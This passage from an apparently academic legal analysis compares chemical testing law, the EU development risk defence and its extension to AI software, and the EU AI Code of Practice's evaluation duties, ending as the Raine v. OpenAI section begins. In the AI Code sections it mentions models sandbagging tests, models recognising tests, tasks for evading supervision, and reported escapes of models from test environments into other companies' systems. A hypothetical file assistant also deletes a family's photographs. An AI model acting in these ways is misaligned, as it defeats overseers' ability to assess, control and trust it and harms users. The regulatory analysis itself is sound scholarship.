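A 1999 survey by the European Chemicals Bureau found similar gaps in Europe, with a basic set of public data for only 14 per cent of high-volume chemicals and no data for 21 per cent. European law at the time required companies to test new chemicals before selling them, but largely exempted those already on the market in 1981. This gave companies a reason to keep using old substances that nobody had studied.

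The European Union reversed the burden in 2006 with a regulation called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards, or it may not sell it. The regulator does not have to suspect a risk first. The requirements increase with the quantity, from a few simple tests at one tonne to long-term animal studies at a thousand. Companies had to register existing substances in stages, ending in 2018.

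REACH also helps when a study is worth its cost to a whole trade but not to any single firm, a problem that negligence law leaves unsolved. Companies that register the same substance must share animal studies and divide the cost fairly. If the hundred firms in the earlier example split the cost of their $5 million study, each would pay $50,000 to avoid $100,000 in losses. The duty is still mostly to test particular substances and doesn't extend to general questions, such as how to predict cancer from a cheap laboratory test, but the whole trade can use the results of each study.

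By the final deadline, more than 13,000 companies had submitted almost 90,000 registrations covering about 21,500 substances. No earlier law had produced information on this scale. The European Chemicals Agency publishes much of it.

But many of the registrations were inadequate. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened more than 1,800 registrations for chemicals sold in the largest quantities. In 2015 it reported that 58 per cent failed to meet the requirements for at least one kind of data. Most of the rest were too complicated to judge without closer study. The European agency checked 286 registrations in 2018 and found important safety information missing from about three-quarters. It had picked many of them because they looked doubtful, so its figure overstates the problem across all registrations. The German screening did not have that bias.

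Many of the gaps involved companies offering arguments in place of tests. A company may leave out a study if it can show that the study is unnecessary, or if it can predict the result from data on a similar chemical. This rule makes sense because REACH treats animal testing as a last resort, and a well-supported comparison can be as informative as a new experiment. But companies often claimed that two chemicals were similar without giving enough evidence.

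They could do this because the agency issues a registration number after checking only that the file is complete. The regulation expressly excludes data quality from that check. In practice, "no data, no market" therefore required only a complete file. Reviewers might assess quality later, but the original regulation required them to examine only 5 per cent of files, and the company could normally keep selling while it argued with them. In 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum to 20 per cent.

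### The American reform of 2016

Congress rewrote the American Act in 2016 with support from both parties. If the EPA needs information to choose which chemicals to assess, or to assess one of them, it can now require tests without first finding that the chemical may be risky. It can do this with a simple order instead of a full regulation. It must assess the chemicals already on the market, starting with those of most concern, and must reach a decision on each new one before production starts. Unlike European law, the Act still doesn't require manufacturers to provide a minimum set of test data with a new chemical.

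Congress removed the circular requirement for evidence, but the EPA has used its new power sparingly and must still give good reasons for its orders. In *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned an order to test an industrial solvent's effects on bird reproduction, because the agency had not supported its claim that the test was necessary. The EPA also needs staff to decide which tests to order and to review the results. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, and linked this to a staff shortage.

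### Why some orders worked better than others

The vinyl chloride rule produced new methods quickly because inspectors could measure the gas in the air, so a firm could not show compliance through written arguments alone. The companies also had a profitable product to protect and many improvements they had not yet tried. The lead recyclers had less money and fewer options, and their regulator tolerated respirators. A measurable limit alone is therefore not enough to produce new methods quickly.

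Such a limit is useful only when somebody already knows what to measure. The Department of Labor could choose 1 part per million because people had died and the mice had tumours. REACH is meant to uncover dangers that nobody has identified, which is harder, and no instrument can show whether a company has looked hard enough. A regulator has to judge the quality of the search, which takes experts and time. When European officials accepted files without making that judgement, many companies supplied the minimum.

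REACH still did far better than the American Act of 1976, which left most old chemicals alone unless the agency could make a case against them. With even a poor file, a regulator can see what evidence is missing and enforce the requirement to supply it. The fairest criticism is that the European Union made companies submit their evidence before sale but mostly didn't examine it until afterwards. German officials had to examine the evidence before they let anyone operate a reactor, which was manageable for a few dozen reactors but would be much harder for 21,500 chemicals.

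## The European development risk defence and its extension to software

Nobody can examine every product before it goes on sale in Europe, so for most products European law relies on compensation after harm occurs. A 1985 directive required each member state to make producers strictly liable under its own law for damage caused by defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

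Article 7(e) of that Directive contains the development risk defence. To use it, a producer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge that existed when the product first went on sale.

### Thalidomide and the compromise of 1985

The argument over this defence began with thalidomide, which a German company sold without prescription from 1957 as a sedative. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Izquierdo Grau writes in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* that the company had run no animal or human trials and that the drug caused malformations in 4,000 babies. In December 1961 a doctor, W. G. McBride, warned in a letter to *The Lancet* that about 20 per cent of babies exposed to the drug had malformations.

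European officials began discussing a product liability law around 1970, after the thalidomide scandal. They had to decide who should pay for a side effect that nobody could have discovered. In 1976 Germany made manufacturers of medicines liable for such side effects, and a draft of the Product Liability Directive from the same year would have extended this liability to all products. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt producers if science could not yet have detected the defect. Governments disagreed about the exemption, and the final text included it but allowed each state to leave it out.

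Both sides could cite thalidomide. The defence might have left thousands of disabled children without compensation, but drug companies could argue that liability for unknowable side effects would discourage new medicines. If Izquierdo Grau is right about the missing trials, the case gives the companies' argument little support, because a firm that ran no tests will struggle to prove that tests would have found nothing.

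Finland and Luxembourg left the defence out altogether. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, France excluded it for products derived from the human body, and Germany kept its stricter rule for medicines.

### The most advanced knowledge, if it was accessible

Britain adopted the defence in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 but changed the wording. Under the Act, a producer had to show that a maker of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission challenged this wording before the European Court of Justice in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), arguing that it turned strict liability into negligence because a producer could win by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions.

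The court agreed with the Commission about what the Directive meant. The test is objective. The producer has to prove that even the most advanced knowledge, from any field, would not have enabled anyone to discover the defect. It does not matter what the particular producer knew or could have found out, or what industry practices and safety standards were. But Britain won the case because its Act required judges to interpret the defence in line with the Directive, and the Commission could not point to a British judgment that had done otherwise.

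The European test is much stricter than the one English judges applied to the knitting factories. Under it, the published tables of hearing loss would have defeated the defence, whatever the official noise limit.

The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation, but left national judges to work out what "accessible" meant. Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court on the case, had taken the view that one isolated opinion that a product might be dangerous was enough to make the risk foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagreed. On that view, if the Directive had existed in 1961, McBride's letter alone would have ruled out the defence for any thalidomide sold afterwards.

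Tesauro limited the relevant knowledge to what had entered the scientific community's "information circuit", taking into account its actual opportunities to spread. In an example he took from the Commission, a researcher in Manchuria discovers the defect and publishes the finding in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for missing it.

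The example of the Manchurian paper has dated because, as Izquierdo Grau points out, translation software and artificial intelligence make it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research. Language is now a poor excuse if the paper is online, although a manufacturer still has to find it among millions of others.

### Research that a company keeps to itself

An English judge, Burton, later suggested that a better modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal was unpublished research kept inside a company's laboratory, though he did not have to decide the point. If he was right, a producer can use the defence even if a competitor had already found the defect and said nothing. That would repeat a problem from the asbestos cases, where a worker could lose a claim against one company because other companies had suppressed the evidence.

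Burton's suggestion may protect fewer producers than it first appears to. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, which can be possible before anybody publishes it. Suppose a competitor found the defect by running a well-known test and kept the report secret. The defendant could have run the same test, so the defence should fail even though the defendant had no access to the report. Secrecy should help the defendant only if the competitor had also invented the test method and kept it secret. On this reading, producers must do whatever testing existing methods allow, but they need not invent new methods.

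The wording leaves the company that did the secret research some room to argue that its discovery was never part of the objective state of knowledge, because the European Court of Justice ignored what the individual producer knew. Neither the court nor Burton had to deal with that argument. Accepting it would be perverse, and a judge could reject it by holding that a company's own files are accessible to that company.

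Such files have also become harder to hide. Under the European Union's 2024 Directive, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented a plausible case, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* reports that Germany's draft law would also let judges require a defendant to compile information it already holds into new documents.

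### Infected blood

Burton made his remark in the High Court case *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products since March 1988. Doctors knew some donated blood carried the infection, but they rarely told patients. Britain did not begin screening donated blood for it until September 1991.

The blood authorities argued that the defence should apply because they had no way of telling which bags carried the virus, so nobody could have discovered the defect in the bag that infected each patient. Burton rejected this. In the extracts that legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reproduces, he reasoned that the defence protects a producer from unknown dangers. Once accessible information reveals a danger, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot identify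 the dangerous items. He applied this rule to the blood authorities even though they had a duty to go on supplying hospitals.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar approach in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that burst because of a hairline crack. Bottlers knew that such cracks occurred, so it did not matter that inspection could not find every one.

Burton also decided that, under the Directive, the authorities' inability to avoid the infections had no bearing on whether the blood was defective. He did so after hearing about twenty days of evidence on what they could have done. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, another High Court judge disagreed and held that a court may consider how easily the producer could have avoided the risk. This disagreement concerns what counts as a defect, and does not make the defence available to producers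 of goods with a known danger.

Burton's rule matters for artificial intelligence because developers know about many kinds of failure that they cannot predict or prevent in a given conversation. For example, a developer that knows its language model sometimes invents facts cannot use the development risk defence merely because it had no way to tell which answers would be false.

### The new Directive and software

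It was debatable whether the 1985 Directive covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces it, defines software as a product. According to the preamble in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or the supplier's servers, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Directive does not apply to information, such as the contents of an e-book, or to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

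The new Directive keeps the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), but the state of knowledge is now judged over a longer period. Under the old Directive, the only relevant time was when the producer put the product into circulation. The new one adds "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, so the model will usually stay within its control for as long as customers can use it.

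The drafting is clumsy because it refers to the state of knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control. A company might therefore argue that it need only prove what was discoverable when the product went on the market. That reading would make the added words about control pointless, and it fits badly with Article 7, under which a court judges a product that remains within the manufacturer's control by the safety people may expect when it leaves that control.

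Article 11(2) of the Directive removes the defence in Article 11(1)(c) for software within the manufacturer's control. Under that defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. A provider therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after release. Article 11(2) does not remove the development risk defence, so the provider can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Some commentators have written that the Directive withdraws this defence for certain AI systems, but the text does not support them. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes the provision correctly.

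The confusion may come from Article 18, which allows member states to exclude the defence. A state that already excludes it may keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. The Directive itself does not exclude the defence for AI products, but a government could use this procedure to exclude it for a category of them.

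### Two families and a deleted photo collection

Suppose a company releases an AI assistant in February 2027 to organise files on home computers. After a rare sequence of requests, the assistant deletes everything. The company has run every suitable test, and no method known at the time could have found the fault. In May a family in Lyon loses its photographs. In September university researchers publish a new method of searching for such sequences, which reveals the fault. The company can still update the assistant but does nothing, and in December a family in Turin loses its photographs too.

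The company could have used the defence against both families under the 1985 Directive, if that Directive covered the assistant at all, because nobody could have discovered the fault in February. Under the new Directive, the company cannot use the defence against the Turin family, because by December existing methods could reveal the fault and the assistant was still within the company's control.

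The company would be in the same position if it had run the new test in September and was still working on a repair. The defence covers only defects that nobody can discover, so a company that knows of a defect nobody can fix must withdraw the product or pay for the damage. The Directive also has no grace period like the two years that the English trial judge gave the larger knitting companies to introduce ear protection.

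The Lyon family's claim is harder. The text does not specify that the relevant period ends when the injury occurs. On a literal reading, the discovery in September defeats the defence for the loss in May as well, because the company still controlled the assistant then. The company would reply that nothing it learned in September could have saved photographs that were already gone. I expect a court would have some sympathy with that reply, because the literal reading would deny the defence to a company that kept maintaining the assistant but might allow it to one that had abandoned the assistant in August.

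Both results also depend on how the court describes the defect. If the court describes it as the risk that the assistant may delete files without permission, the industry probably knew of it in February, and under Burton's rule the company would have no defence against either family. If the court describes it as the particular sequence of requests, nobody knew of it until September. The Japanese judges in the Minamata cases took the broad approach, and Pearce took the narrow one in Doughty's case.

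If a court described the failure very broadly, almost nothing of the defence would remain, because every AI developer knows that its models sometimes misbehave. A very narrow description would let a developer plead ignorance each time a familiar failure appeared in a slightly different form. A court could reasonably ask whether developers knew enough about this type of failure to test for it or warn people about it.

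### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals and those who take over their rights, such as heirs or an insurer that has paid them, can claim under the Directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and anything they use exclusively for work.

Lost or corrupted data also counts as damage, unless the owner uses it for professional purposes. The families could therefore claim for their photographs, but a wedding photographer could not claim for losing a client's pictures. A family that could restore everything from a free backup would have suffered no material loss. Compensation for sentimental value depends on national law.

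The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. If an AI system makes a disastrous trade for a bank or exposes thousands of medical records, the victims must generally rely on other laws.

Within those limits, the rules favour claimants. The Directive drops the €500 threshold for property damage, and a company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service. If a product's technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that they are likely. The court must then presume them, although the company can rebut the presumption. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an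 injury was slow to appear.

### Uneven adoption

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products released after 9 December, and the old Directive covered those released before 9 December, so neither covered products released on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. An AI system already on sale by then may also come under the new rules if its maker later substantially modifies it.

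Member states have been slow to adopt the Directive. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* listed Hungary as the only one that had passed the necessary legislation. Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden had published drafts. In early December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline. A directive does not on its own give people a claim against a private company, so claimants in a state that misses the deadline must rely on existing national law until that state implements the Directive.

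The states' choices about the defence will matter as much as the date. If Finland and Luxembourg notify the Commission and keep their current rules excluding the defence, the company in the example could be liable to a family in Helsinki for a loss in May 2027 but have an arguable defence against the family in Lyon.

Britain has left the EU and kept its 1987 Act, but CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must adopt the new Directive. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

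### Should the defence cover AI?

Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 draft of the Directive, argued that lawmakers should remove the defence for products that contain AI, or that courts should interpret it very narrowly. These products can make decisions that their producers did not predict. He feared that producers would use this unpredictability to escape liability, leaving people injured by such decisions without compensation.

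An argument from *Beshada*, the New Jersey asbestos case, supports him. The judges pointed out that the state of the art depends partly on what an industry spends on safety research. AI companies employ many of the people who develop tests for their models, so they have considerable influence over what anyone can discover. The defence gives them a reason to develop tests slowly, because a new method of finding faults ends the defence for every product still within a company's control. Without the defence, a company would have to pay for the harm whether or not the fault was discoverable, so it would gain by finding the fault before its customers did.

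Claimants who lose because of the defence also have few other ways to get compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). That leaves national law, which usually requires claimants to prove fault, and a company that could not have discovered a danger will rarely be at fault for failing to prevent it.

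On the other side, Izquierdo Grau reports that most respondents to the Commission's consultation opposed deleting the defence. This is weak evidence on the merits, since many businesses would have had an interest in keeping it. The objections to *Beshada* are stronger. Companies can neither research nor easily insure against a danger that nobody could have imagined, and they might therefore keep useful products off the European market. Finland and Luxembourg have managed without the defence for decades, which is some evidence against this, but they are small markets, and a company may accept a risk there that it would not accept across the whole Union.

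Abolishing the defence would also affect small companies. A start-up that builds a medical app on another company's model is the manufacturer of the app, and would be liable for faults in the model that neither company could have found. It could try to recover the money from the model's developer, but only after paying the patient.

The longer period of control already deals with much of the problem, because a company can no longer ignore a danger that comes to light after release. The remaining problem is mostly harm that happens before anyone could have known of the danger, as in the Lyon example. For that harm, the case for abolishing the defence is strongest for the few large developers that control both the models and much of the research into their faults, and weakest for small firms that only build on those models. Article 18 does not allow a state to distinguish between companies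 by size, but it does allow a state to exclude the defence for a specific category of products. A government could try to define that category as the most capable general-purpose models, which very few companies make.

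## The European AI code: adopting and advancing the state of the art

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already treats the most capable general-purpose models as a separate category. Article 55 gives the companies that make them four duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. A company can breach these duties even if nobody suffers harm, whereas product liability requires damage.

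Article 55 covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and that has a significant impact on the European market. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. The experts who later drafted detailed guidance assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier.

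### A voluntary code under a binding law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The Commission published guidance in July 2025 as a code in three chapters. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten safety and security commitments for makers of models with systemic risk.

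Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies within Article 55 must obey the Act whether or not they sign. The Commission says the Code creates no new obligations and only offers one way to meet the existing ones. Signatories have less paperwork because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, concentrates on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission has promised them stricter controls, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). CSET describes the advantage of signing as a presumption of conformity. That presumption can't be a complete defence, since the drafters wrote that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

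By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and was still not listed as a signatory.

### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

The code defines "best practice" as the methods that the makers of these models accept, at the time, as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It defines the "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative than either.

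Suppose every large developer checks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon by giving it a multiple-choice quiz, and all agree that this is enough. The quiz is then best practice, because the definition depends on their agreement. Then a university group shows that the quiz misses dangerous abilities that appear only when the model guides a novice through practical work. Studies with novices become the state of the art, no matter how many developers still prefer the quiz. If even those studies are too crude to reveal the danger, an appropriate measure has to go beyond them.

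The makers of these models therefore can't set the standard by agreeing among themselves, as the American car makers allegedly did with exhaust controls. This mattered in 2025 because industry practice was poor, and a standard based on custom would have excused it. CSET cited assessments that found that almost no firms had defined acceptable levels of risk and that fewer than half of those reviewed reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism.

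The definitions don't resolve the objection from *Beshada* that an industry can hold back the state of the art by neglecting research. They also don't expressly require the knowledge to be accessible, so it is unclear whether a method that one company keeps secret counts as the state of the art for its competitors.

The Act sets a lower standard for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Under Article 8, these systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" bring the standard close to what the Code calls best practice, and to the lowest of the three German grades. A maker of recruitment software can point to a professional consensus, which is often not enough for a frontier developer that has signed the Code. The difference is reasonable, because thousands of firms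 make ordinary software and need a standard they can look up. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### What signatories must do

The safety chapter opens with recitals, which explain its purpose and guide its interpretation, before setting out the commitments. In recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them "to adopt at least the state of the art". They may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, if a model can't answer elementary questions about viruses, its developer doesn't need an expensive laboratory study to conclude that it can't help anyone design a virus. The exception doesn't apply if the simpler test leaves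 doubt.

Each signatory must write a safety framework explaining how it will manage the risks from its models, and Measure 1.3 requires it to keep this framework at least state of the art. The signatory must reassess the framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. A serious accident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

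Signatories must also reopen their assessment of a model if new developments undermine their reasons for thinking it safe. The drafters' example is a materially better evaluation method. So a new test may force a company to re-examine a model it has already released, much as a new test can end the development risk defence.

The main testing duty is in Measure 3.2, which requires signatories to evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company can't excuse itself by saying it had no reason to look for a particular failure, which is roughly what Chisso argued about the mercury in its waste.

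Appendix 3 specifies how thorough the evaluations must be. Much of it concerns elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it extra training, tools or computing time. Without elicitation, a dangerous model can look harmless. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to address both problems and at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model.

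The appendix also requires testers to have relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' experience, and gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The company must give testers enough staff and computing power, engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside experts must normally test the model too. Measure 8.2 makes management responsible for ensuring that the people who manage risk have suitable staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum amounts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) links this measure to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

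The duty to install safeguards is looser. Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be appropriate and robust enough to resist attacks such as jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around the model's restrictions. The measure's examples range from filtering the training data to techniques that offer "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", but a signatory may choose others. The measure doesn't mention the state of the art, although recital (a) and the definition of "appropriate" still apply. Appendix 3 requires state-of-the-art tests of whether the safeguards work. A company may therefore rely on a simple filter if the best available attacks don't defeat it.

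If signatories rely on a best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method to show that they are following the Code, Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a record of why they chose it. The AI Office can ask for this record at any time. A company that chose best practice over a more advanced method will need to give a better reason than that its competitors do the same.

### Whether encouragement amounts to a duty

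In recital (f), signatories recognise that the chapter "should encourage" them to advance the state of the art in safety and security. This encouragement is not binding, and no commitment repeats it. Signatories promise to use the state of the art, but not to advance it. Measure 3.5 mentions supporting outside scientists who study a model, but only as one example of how a company might monitor the model after release.

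The commitments arguably create a research duty anyway. Signatories must use appropriate safeguards, and "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose. If no existing safeguard is suitable, a signatory has to develop one that is. Recital (i) supports this reading because it requires everyone to interpret the commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

However, the Commission insists that the Code adds nothing to the Act, and Article 55 does not mention research. A company can also avoid the need for a new safeguard by abandoning the model. The more convincing interpretation is that research can become a condition of releasing a model.

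Even then, the research concerns the company's own model, so the Code's binding duty is to test, which may sometimes require new methods. Unlike REACH, the Code does not make companies share their studies. Signatories only recognise, in a recital, the advantages of sharing evaluation methods. A developer may keep a new test to itself, and its competitors may wait for someone else to pay for one.

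### When no adequate test exists

Suppose a company has trained a model that behaves perfectly in every test, but its researchers have evidence that the model recognises tests. They can't find out how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real, and no published method would let them.

Every company that signs the code must assess the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It must also assess three other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must apply the best methods available and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. If it has no reliable numbers, it may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate".

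Commitment 4 then determines whether the company may go ahead. For each of the four risks, the company must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explained how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In applying them, it must add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that its tests underestimate the model. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

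Suppose the company's limit is 50 per cent on a set of tasks that involve evading supervision. The model completes 35 per cent, but similar tests have sometimes given results 20 points too low. Adding a 20-point margin gives 55 per cent, so the company may not proceed. It then develops a better test, accurate to within 5 points, on which the model scores 38 per cent. With the smaller margin the total is 43 per cent, and the company may proceed. No measure required this research, but the company had as much reason to do it as to release the model.

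So the company doesn't have to invent a method. It may accept some uncertainty if the margin covers it, and must hold back if it doesn't. In recital (g), signatories also recognise the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. That favours a generous margin, though the recital's only specific guidance is to consider where current trends are leading.

On paper this is close to the German rule for reactors, under which a missing precaution was a reason to refuse the licence. But German officials decided whether a reactor could run, while an AI company sets its own criteria and safety margin and decides for itself whether to proceed. The company need not give the AI Office its report on a model until the day the model goes on the market, and the Office may allow up to 15 more working days if it has an interim report and considers that the company is acting in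 good faith.

CSET points out that setting criteria in advance prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance to suit a launch. This does constrain the company, although it chose the tolerance in the first place and can revise its framework if it records how and why. The margin is a bigger weakness. A company that has never studied how far its tests underestimate its models may in good faith choose a margin of 5 points when it needs 20, and then release a model that a better-informed company would have held back. A company can therefore still benefit from not knowing how inaccurate its tests are, unless the AI Office questions its margin.

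A company may also try to justify a risk by pointing to its competitors. Marginal-risk clauses in some developers' frameworks count only the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose, so the risk may look small if a rival has released an equally dangerous model. The AI Office addressed these clauses in July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with the companies. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, it allowed them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Without that limit, each company could use the others' conduct to excuse its own, which Hand refused to allow in *The T.J. Hooper*.

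### Smaller developers

Recital (h) lets small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 employees in EU law) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750) comply in simpler ways. They may report on their models in less detail and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. A single director may oversee risk management where a larger company would need a committee or an independent board. The AI Office may also exempt them from some reporting.

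With these concessions, a small developer has less paperwork but must still meet the same state of the art, the same standard of evaluation and the same conditions for releasing a model. That makes sense because the danger depends on the model, not on how many people the developer employs. A company that can pay to train a frontier model is also unlikely to be poor, even if it has few staff. The chapter doesn't apply to companies that only build products on someone else's model, so the start-up with a medical app has no duties under it, although product liability law treats the start-up as a manufacturer.

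### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that went on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission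 can fine a company for a misleading answer, and can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient.

On 6 November the Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, she said, was that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She added that the Commission could open investigations.

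It is uncertain whether the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question for models that escape from testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act regulates companies because they place models on the European market, but a company may be testing a model it has not released. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout development, including before release. But if the Code can't extend the Act, their agreement doesn't settle whether the Act covers incidents involving unreleased models.

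### What companies and campaigners object to

When Meta refused to sign, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His concern about uncertainty was reasonable, because the forefront of research keeps changing and companies have no fixed standard to consult. But the German court in the Kalkar case reasoned that fixed figures go out of date, and this applies even more strongly to AI, because AI methods change faster than reactors do.

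His other complaint, that the Code exceeds the Act, is harder to judge. The Commission denies it, but the Code defines the state of the art more strictly than the Act's wording requires. Article 55 refers to "standardised" protocols, which suggests established methods, whereas the Code refers to the forefront of research. A company that has not signed could argue for the milder reading. If a court would have adopted the stricter reading anyway, signatories gave up little by accepting it.

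Safety advocates mostly want the Commission to enforce the rules more firmly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to European leaders from three campaign and research groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims. They also wanted the Commission to go beyond requests for information where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. CSET had earlier criticised how little the Code requires companies to publish. Companies need only publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

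The advocates' objection is the more serious one, because a regulator that doesn't know the state of the art can't tell whether a company has adopted it. It could end up checking only that the reports are complete, as happened under REACH. When the AI Code's drafters finished in 2025, they warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, presumably tests that outsiders run from inside a company.

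The Commission's November questions suggest that it understands the problem. Uuk cites a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If new models are harder to monitor, methods that were good enough for last year's models may not be good enough for the next ones. Commitment 4 would then require a wider safety margin, even if the companies' test results had not changed.

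## Raine v. OpenAI and American negligence law

The European Commission can question a developer before its model has hurt anyone. In the United States, people who say a chatbot has hurt them are suing under the much older law of negligence. The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson (2026), his family's law firm. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.

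### Allegations and answers

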